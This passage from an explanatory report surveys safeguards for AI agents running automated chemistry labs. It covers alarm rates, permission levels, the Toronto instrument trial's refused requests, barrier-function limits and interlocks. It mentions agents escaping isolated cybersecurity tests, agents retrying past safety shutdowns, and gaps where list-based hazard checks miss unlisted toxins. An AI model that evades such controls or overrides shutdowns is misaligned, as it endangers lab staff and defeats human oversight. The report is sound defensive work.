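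The example supports checking sequences, but less strongly than it first appears to. The second call already contained the structure of the target, which SciTrace identified as a Schedule 1 compound, so a good list match should have stopped the agent then. Chemists doing legitimate work also routinely search, plan and simulate, so the same sequence would have been unremarkable with a different target. Detection is harder when every ingredient and intermediate is common and only the final use is harmful. Software may then have nothing chemical to detect, however many steps it examines.

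Checking longer histories reduces users' privacy somewhat and causes more false alarms. A chemist who works on pesticides one month and on protective equipment the next may look suspicious when software combines the two projects. The laboratory needs to keep enough history to see a dangerous plan develop, and it needs a person who can ask the chemist for an explanation.

### Why most alarms are false

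Hazard checks have the same problem with rare threats as supplier screening, but they also look for accident hazards, which are more common. In an invented example, a group of laboratories runs 200,000 procedures a year. Two are deliberate attempts at misuse, and 400 contain a serious accident hazard that the designer overlooked. A check flags 95% of each kind, along with 2% of harmless procedures. Real checks could perform much worse.

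| Kind of procedure | Number a year | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 2 | 1.9 |
| Serious accident hazard | 400 | 380 |
| Harmless | 199,598 | about 3,992 |

The laboratories would get about 4,374 alarms a year. Roughly 9% would concern a real accident hazard, and only one in 2,300 misuse. At 20 minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 1,460 hours a year, close to a full-time job for one person.

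A more precise check would help with accidents far more than with misuse. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, and the check still caught as many dangerous procedures, it would raise about 580 alarms. Almost two-thirds of these would be real accident hazards, but only about one in 300 would be misuse. The check would detect both equally well, so the difference comes entirely from how rare misuse is.

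The laboratories could instead send each flagged procedure to a second check and alert a person only if both checks agreed. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, false alarms would fall from about 3,992 to 80, but the system would miss about 39 accident hazards instead of 20. Independence is hard to achieve because two language models that learned from similar texts may make the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues argue that safety can't rest on one generative model approving another. A list match or a measured reaction hazard would make a better second check.

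### Who should review the alarms?

For accident hazards, the reviewer should be a chemist who knows the equipment and has time to ask questions. Vanderbilt University's *Novel Chemicals with Unknown Hazards* (2023) follows the traditional arrangement, in which the head of the laboratory or its designated safety person must approve the work before anyone uses such a chemical. This makes sense when a group makes a few new compounds a month. But an AI agent could propose hundreds, and the head of the laboratory may also be the person who most wants the results. Someone outside the project should therefore review the most hazardous proposals.

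Reviewing suspected misuse requires different expertise, because a chemist may recognise that a product is toxic without being able to tell whether the customer's explanation is true. The reviewer needs access to the customer's records and earlier requests, and the authority to delay the work or contact the police. The reviewer should keep the details confidential, because most of the people they investigate will be innocent.

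King recommends institutional review of research that could have harmful uses, and mandatory human authorisation for high-risk experiments. But existing committees may struggle with the volume of proposals. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that boards that review research on people and animals may receive many more once AI systems start writing them. These boards also have the wrong expertise for much of this work. A specialist in informed consent, for example, can't be expected to know whether a reaction will overheat.

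Adding reviewers won't be enough if they learn that almost every alarm is false. After approving 2,000 harmless procedures, even a conscientious reviewer may approve the next one without reading it properly. Laboratories can reduce this risk by sending reviewers only the alarms that match their expertise and telling them which step or substance caused each one. They can also test reviewers by planting a few dangerous procedures in the queue, making sure no machine can run them, and counting how many the reviewers stop.

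## How does an automated laboratory decide which AI commands to carry out?

An automated laboratory has to let an AI agent propose actions without giving it the authority to carry them out. Otherwise, the agent could send the robot a dangerous procedure that a reviewer had rejected. To heat a vessel, the textile company's agent should only be able to send a request. Other software, which the agent can't change, then runs an authorization check and passes the command to the heater only if the request is within the agent's permissions.

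### Limiting what an agent can request

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which is about agents for scientific computing, distinguishes an agent's identity, which links each action to a user, from its authorization, which determines what it may do without asking. At the "assist" level, the agent makes suggestions and the user carries them out. At "approve", the agent carries out actions itself but needs the user's confirmation for those with wider effects, including every job it submits. At "autopilot", it needs no confirmation.

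An agent at the "approve" level can edit its project's files freely but must ask before writing anywhere else, because it might otherwise alter the settings that restrict it. A laboratory would have the same problem if its agent could edit the file containing a reactor's temperature limit.

*From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a simpler rule for an agent that can run experiments and operate instruments. The agent can read data and check an instrument's status at any time, but a user must approve every action that changes something. How much this protects people depends on how much a single approval covers, which could be one transfer of liquid or a campaign of 200 experiments.

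*PUDA* (2026) presents control software for self-driving laboratories that restricts the form of an AI agent's requests. The agent chooses a named command and fills in the numbers. Driver code then moves the hardware. People have already reviewed this code, and the agent can't rewrite it during an experiment. But a permitted command can still contain a dangerous number, such as a temperature far too high for the vessel. *PUDA* leaves limits on these numbers to the driver, validation software, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human review.

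A laboratory can also require someone to be physically present. In the system that *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes, a robot can't start a campaign until a technician has completed its setup, and the setup screen opens only on the robot's own computer. A remote agent can ask for the setup but can't complete it.

### The University of Toronto's system

The best-documented chemical example comes from the University of Toronto. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues described an agent that used a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture into its components and measures the mass of their molecules. The goal was to find the conditions that produced the most of an organic dye. Of the 28 small wells on a plate, 24 contained reactions under different conditions and four were controls. The agent chose a well to measure, interpreted the result and used it to choose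 the next well.

Before a campaign, a researcher describes what it should achieve and the agent drafts limits for it. These cover the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume of each sample, the maximum number of measurements and the wells the agent may use. The researcher can accept or reject the draft on an approval card, and must also turn on a separate switch that enables the agent to act. The agent can then submit measurements without asking for approval each time, as long as it stays within the limits.

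Each request then goes through several checks in order. The agent process, the ordinary software surrounding the language model, checks that the request is within the campaign limits, that the researcher has enabled execution, and that nobody has pressed the emergency stop. A second service confirms that the user has access to the project and that the sample exists. The device service, which runs on the instrument's computer, then reserves the instrument, compares the method with an approved list, and checks the queue and the instrument's state. Finally, the system checks whether the measurement has started.

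If a request fails, the agent receives an error message explaining why. It can correct the request and try again, but it can't approve its own campaign, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls.

### What happened in the trial

During the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls in the main workspace. The software refused or deferred 12 requests, nine in the agent process and three at the instrument.

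| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not enabled execution | 1 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Device service |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Device service |

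The agent generally responded sensibly when the software refused a command. When it tried to start a measurement before the researcher had enabled execution, the software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted the request in the shared workspace for the researcher to consider.

Twelve of the 465 calls were refused, or about 2.6%, but many of the 465 only read files or analysed data. Ten of the refusals were for requests to measure a well, while 31 measurements requested by the agent went ahead. Refusals were therefore much more common among requests that could affect the instrument.

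Most of the refusals prevented wasted time rather than danger. Only one, issued before the researcher had enabled execution, was clearly about the agent's authority. The agent never submitted an unapproved method or exceeded its measurement limit, so the trial provides little evidence of how those checks would work against an agent that tried to get around them.

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. This shows it could do useful work alone when things went well. The software's ranking of the conditions matched a separate analysis of the same measurements, and three organic chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product.

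Another refusal, too late to be included in the published count, shows why the instrument needs its own checks. The agent resubmitted a failed well at the researcher's request, but the device service rejected the command because someone was operating the instrument directly through the manufacturer's software. A check based only on the campaign's records could easily have missed that the instrument was in use.

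### The limits of the Toronto trial

The agent selected measurements but did not prepare any reactions. It had suggested the conditions to test, but chemists reviewed the design and people filled the wells by hand. The reactions had finished before the agent could use the instrument. A poor choice of measurement could waste a sample or an hour of instrument time, but mixing the wrong chemicals could injure someone. Liu and colleagues propose extending the system to preparation next, which would be a much harder test of the same safeguards.

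One change also bypassed the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record. The change did no harm, and the campaign used only 20 measurements. But an approved limit offers less protection if people can change it without a new approval. People will find a way around a system that makes ordinary changes impossible, so the simplest remedy is an amendment button that brings up another approval card.

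The agent process enforces the campaign limits and the emergency stop, so a fault or break-in there could disable several protections at once. The device service would still check the method and the state of the instrument, but the published description doesn't include a check that the number of measurements stays within what the researcher approved. Agents have broken out of supposedly isolated cybersecurity tests, so a laboratory should also enforce its most important limits on the instrument's own computer.

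Nobody used the emergency stop during the trial. It is designed to block new submissions and keep the agent from resuming until a person releases it, but it lets the current measurement finish, which is reasonable when a measurement takes minutes and uses a tiny sample. A reactor needs a stop that turns off the heating and the supply of ingredients but keeps the cooling and ventilation running, because cutting all the power could make an overheating reaction worse.

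Liu and colleagues also ran 23 simulated campaigns with stored results from the same plate, using Claude Opus 5 as the agent's language model. When it was allowed eight or more measurements, the agent always identified the best condition. It typically measured that condition on about its seventh attempt, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. In the only campaign with a limit of 28, it worked through the plate in sequence and reached the best condition on its 21st attempt.

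These few runs on one plate suggest that a tight limit may hinder the research less than a laboratory might expect, but they don't establish how efficient the agent is, especially without a comparison with standard optimisation software. A researcher unsure how much freedom an agent needs could start with a small allowance and approve more after seeing the first results.

### Keeping a reaction within safe limits

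The Toronto checks determine whether the agent may make a measurement. A laboratory that lets an agent control a reaction also has to keep the temperature, pressure and other conditions safe throughout. *Safe-SDL* proposes a mathematical way to do this.

It starts with a permitted operating region, an idea it borrows from self-driving cars. The state of the laboratory, x, includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of moving parts, stocks of materials and progress through the procedure. Each limit is a function c(x) that is zero or negative when the laboratory is within that limit. If a vessel must not exceed 80 °C, for example, the function is T − 80, where T is its temperature in degrees Celsius. The laboratory is inside the permitted region only if it satisfies every limit.

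Being inside the region isn't enough. A vessel at 79 °C is within its limit, but if it is warming quickly, it may pass 80 °C before anything can stop it. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, which measures the remaining safety margin and restricts how fast it may shrink. For the vessel, the margin is:

h = 80 − T

The control rule, in a common form, is:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

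Here γ is a positive constant that determines how quickly the vessel may approach its limit. Because the margin shrinks as the temperature rises, the rule becomes:

heating rate ≤ γ × (80 − T)

In an invented example, the vessel is at 76 °C and γ is 0.5 per minute. The temperature may then rise by no more than 0.5 × (80 − 76) = 2 °C per minute. The software would cut an agent's request for 5 °C per minute to 2 and leave a request for 1.5 unchanged.

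The permitted heating rate falls as the vessel gets closer to the limit. At 79 °C it is 0.5 °C per minute, and at 80 °C it is zero. If the agent kept requesting 5 °C per minute, the vessel would reach about 78.5 °C after two minutes and 79.7 °C after five, but would not pass 80 °C. A higher γ would allow faster heating at first but require the rate to be cut more sharply later.

Real equipment often has several controls, such as a heater and a pump that adds an ingredient. *Safe-SDL* uses the following rule to choose the settings, where u is the set of commands that the software could send:

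choose the permitted u that minimises ‖u − agent's request‖²

The software finds the safe commands closest to what the agent requested. With a single heater, it chooses the lower of the requested rate and the permitted one.

### When the guarantee fails

The mathematics guarantees safety only if the sensors are accurate. If the thermometer reads 4 °C too low, the software will treat a vessel at 80 °C as if it were at 76 °C and allow more heating. The true temperature could then climb towards 84 °C while every reading stayed below 80 °C. *Safe-SDL* recommends that independent sensors agree before a safety-critical step. A second identical thermometer in the same badly chosen spot would add little protection.

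The software also needs a correct model of the reaction. Suppose the reaction warms the vessel by 1.5 °C per minute. At 76 °C, the heater may add only 0.5 °C per minute, because the limit of 2 °C per minute applies to the total. If the model leaves out the heat of the reaction, the software will let the heater add the full 2 °C per minute, and the temperature will rise by 3.5 °C per minute.

At 80 °C, the cooling system would have to remove all the heat that the reaction produces. If it can't, no command will satisfy the rule, however quickly the software responds. The definition of a control barrier function therefore requires that a command that satisfies the rule exist at every point in the safe region. Engineers have to show this for the actual vessel, and a larger batch may need a new calculation because it loses heat more slowly.

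Slow updates can cause a similar failure. If the software updated the heating rate only every three minutes, a vessel heating at 2 °C per minute could go from 76 °C to 82 °C before the next update, so the controller has to act much faster than the reaction can change.

These requirements are easiest to meet for familiar chemistry, but a self-driving laboratory is often most useful for reactions that nobody has studied. For those, *Safe-SDL* suggests conservative assumptions about heat until experiments provide better data. The laboratory would therefore start with small amounts and low temperatures, even if the agent predicts a mild reaction.

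### Simulating an experiment before running it

*Safe-SDL* also proposes a fixed sequence for every physical operation. The agent first creates a request. The laboratory then reserves the equipment and records its current state, so that another agent can't change the vessel during the check. A simulation runs the whole operation, and software tests the predicted conditions against the permitted region. The equipment carries out the command only after these checks. Sensors monitor the run, and the laboratory then confirms that the result matches the request. If any step fails, the system aborts and records what happened.

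Simulating the whole operation matters because a reaction can start and finish at a safe temperature but overheat in between. In *Safe-SDL*'s main chemical example, an agent proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a dangerous spike in temperature, so the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst slowly, which passes. *Safe-SDL* describes this as a documented intervention. The example explains the method well, but it is weak evidence that the method works, because the paper doesn't name the reaction and leaves results from real deployments to future versions.

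In a Google study, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) tested a simulation called VERID with a real liquid-handling robot. At one point, the AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulation rejected the movement because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was only 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven tips, and the robot avoided a collision.

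VERID missed subtler problems. In a dilution test, each step should have carried half the dye forward, but some steps carried about 70% because dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person found the cause by watching a video taken from the side. In another test, a film of dye inside the pipette tips added about 41% to the intended amount. These errors only spoil the data when the liquid is food colouring, but an extra 41% of a reactive ingredient could be dangerous, and a simulation that assumes perfect pipetting would not predict it.

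In supervised runs, VERID has the operator approve the exact script that the simulation has checked, so the agent can't substitute another version afterwards. VERID also checks the script again just before the robot starts, in case the state of the equipment has changed. Both are good precautions, and a laboratory could use them even without a detailed simulation.

### Turning safety rules into software

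Someone has to write the limits that the software enforces. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic way to specify and enforce safety rules for different devices. The rules are meant to prevent mistakes by inexperienced researchers, such as entering a position that makes a robot arm hit an expensive instrument. An AI agent could make the same mistake, and the same rule would stop it.

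Laboratories already have many safety rules in manuals and written procedures, but software can't enforce them in that form. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate them into checks that software can run. For example, a rule against mixing two chemicals becomes a check on every command to pour, transfer or mix. The check blocks the command if the destination vessel already contains an incompatible chemical. Other rules can modify a command or let it pass.

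Yang and colleagues tested the checks on simulated robots, using rules from sources that the model had not seen in training. The rate of unsafe events fell from 39.5% with checks the model wrote before this training to 23.8% with the full system. The rate at which the checks wrongly stopped safe actions also fell, from 11.3% to 6.2%. This is a useful improvement, but an unsafe event rate of 23.8% is still far too high for a laboratory to depend on the system. A better use for the model would be to draft checks for a safety specialist to correct, since each rule needs translating only once but may apply to thousands of experiments.

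### Software, hardware and people

A software limit is flexible and can return an error explaining why a command was refused, but it depends on working code and sensors. A hardware interlock is a physical or electrical device that prevents a dangerous action, such as a switch that cuts power to a heater when someone opens the door. The agent can't override the switch through persuasion or remote edits. A relief valve is even simpler because it opens under pressure without any software.

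| Control | Main strength | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Software limit | Adjusts to changing conditions | Bad sensor data, a wrong model, a bug or an unauthorised change |
| Hardware interlock | Can stop the equipment when the control software fails | Wear, poor maintenance, or a danger its designers didn't consider |
| Relief valve or rupture disk | Releases pressure without power or software | The wrong size, a blockage, or a toxic release into an unprotected room |
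| Human approval | Can take purpose and unusual chemistry into account | Haste, missing information or lack of expertise |

Physical protection is worth having even on modest equipment. *Tool Crash Detection*, a guide for the open-source laboratory robot Science Jubilee, warns users that they will "almost certainly" crash the machine at some point, perhaps by clicking the wrong button or leaving something in its path. Most crashes may be minor, but some could spill chemicals or crush someone's hand, so the guide recommends crash detection for scientific work.

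Some processes are too fast for a person to supervise. *Safe-SDL* mentions a heating technique that exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. Nobody could read a warning and press a button in that time, so the protection has to be built into the equipment. The best design may limit the available energy. If a heater is too weak to bring the vessel above 80 °C, a software failure can't make it do so, although the reaction could still produce heat of its own.

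People are most useful before an experiment and when something unexpected happens. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, reports that an agent from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory checks its own instructions for a robot but still needs an expert involved. A self-check may repeat the mistake that produced the instructions, while an expert can ask whether the experiment makes sense.

*Safe-SDL* proposes that laboratories reduce supervision in stages. At first, a person approves every step. Later, the system acts while a person watches, and eventually it works alone within strict limits. It is given more autonomy after a record of safe operation, typically hundreds of successful runs, and loses it automatically after an incident. This approach is sensible, but even after 300 runs without an incident, the standard 95% upper limit on the true incident rate is about 1% per run. A good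 record with harmless dyes is also weak evidence that the system can safely handle a new reaction that produces a lot of heat.

Companies also have an incentive to handle routine problems without people. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, claims to have demonstrated AI recovering from errors on a group of connected laboratory machines without user intervention. Automatic recovery could save an overnight experiment after a harmless loading mistake, but an error sometimes means that a safeguard has worked. An agent that keeps retrying may force a jammed part through or restart a heater that had shut down for good reason.

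The system in *La Agente Óptima* is a good compromise because it lets the agent recover from some faults but requires a person to intervene if the same fault happens twice in a row. The software recognises a repeated fault by its type and the device involved, because the times and volumes in error messages change on every attempt. It also stores the count of repeated faults permanently, so restarting the server doesn't reset it.

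### How much of this exists

The kinds of evidence for these systems differ greatly. Kumar and colleagues warn against crediting a language model with results that also depend on controllers, sensors and other software. The same caution applies to safety, because an agent may cause no accidents only because the equipment around it is good or because it does very little.

| System | Strongest evidence | Proposed or untested |
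|---|---|---|
| Toronto system | Checks refused 12 requests during real measurements | Preparing reactions, assessing hazards and using the emergency stop |
| VERID | The simulation rejected an impossible movement before a real robot tried it | Rejecting hazardous mixtures, and screening for biological threats |
| LabGuard | Better checks reduced unsafe events on simulated robots | Protection in a working chemistry laboratory |
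| Safe-SDL | Established mathematics, and examples from other systems | Measured results from using the whole framework |

The evidence is strongest for controlling access to an instrument and catching impossible movements, and much weaker for letting an agent run hazardous reactions. VERID's design includes rules against dangerous mixtures, but its trials used only dyes and water, so they couldn't test those rules. None of the trials described here combined a reaction that could overheat, an agent that chose the conditions, and a barrier function that restrained the agent. A laboratory could first test such a system with warm water, deliberately giving the agent bad sensor readings and excessive temperature targets, before trying a reaction that produces its own heat.

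### A safe run can still make a harmful product

Suppose the textile company's agent designs a new dye, which turns out to be highly toxic, and asks the laboratory to make it. The agent has permission to use the equipment, and the experiment passes every mechanical and thermal check because the vessel stays below 80 °C, the robot hits nothing and no liquid escapes.

The control system has worked as designed, but the barrier function in the example contains only temperature, and an authorization check does not assess hazards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in the Toronto system, whose checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest having a chemical-safety agent such as El Agente Seguro check for hazards before a researcher approves the campaign. If the AI running the campaign could change the recipe partway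 through, the laboratory would have to repeat the hazard check after each change.

*Safe-SDL* would include chemical rules in the permitted region, for example by blocking scheduled chemicals and allowing only approved materials. These rules would stop some dangerous experiments even if someone had tricked the agent into proposing them, but like other checks against a list, they could miss an unlisted toxic product.

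The laboratory may misidentify what it has made. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an automated synthesis produced an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The mass measurement couldn't distinguish the two, so the system went on to the next reaction and produced a complex mixture. The experiment failed, but no one was injured. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which can distinguish molecules with the same mass. In the Toronto trial, the researchers confirmed the product by separately making a known sample of the dye and comparing the two.

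A laboratory can reduce the danger by requiring new authorization for anything done after the reaction. Permission to run a small reaction in a closed vessel does not have to include permission to open the vessel, make a larger batch or send the product to anyone. A chemist could grant those permissions after confirming the product's identity and assessing its toxicity. If the textile company's agent made 20 new dyes overnight, they would all still be in the machine when the chemist arrived in the morning.
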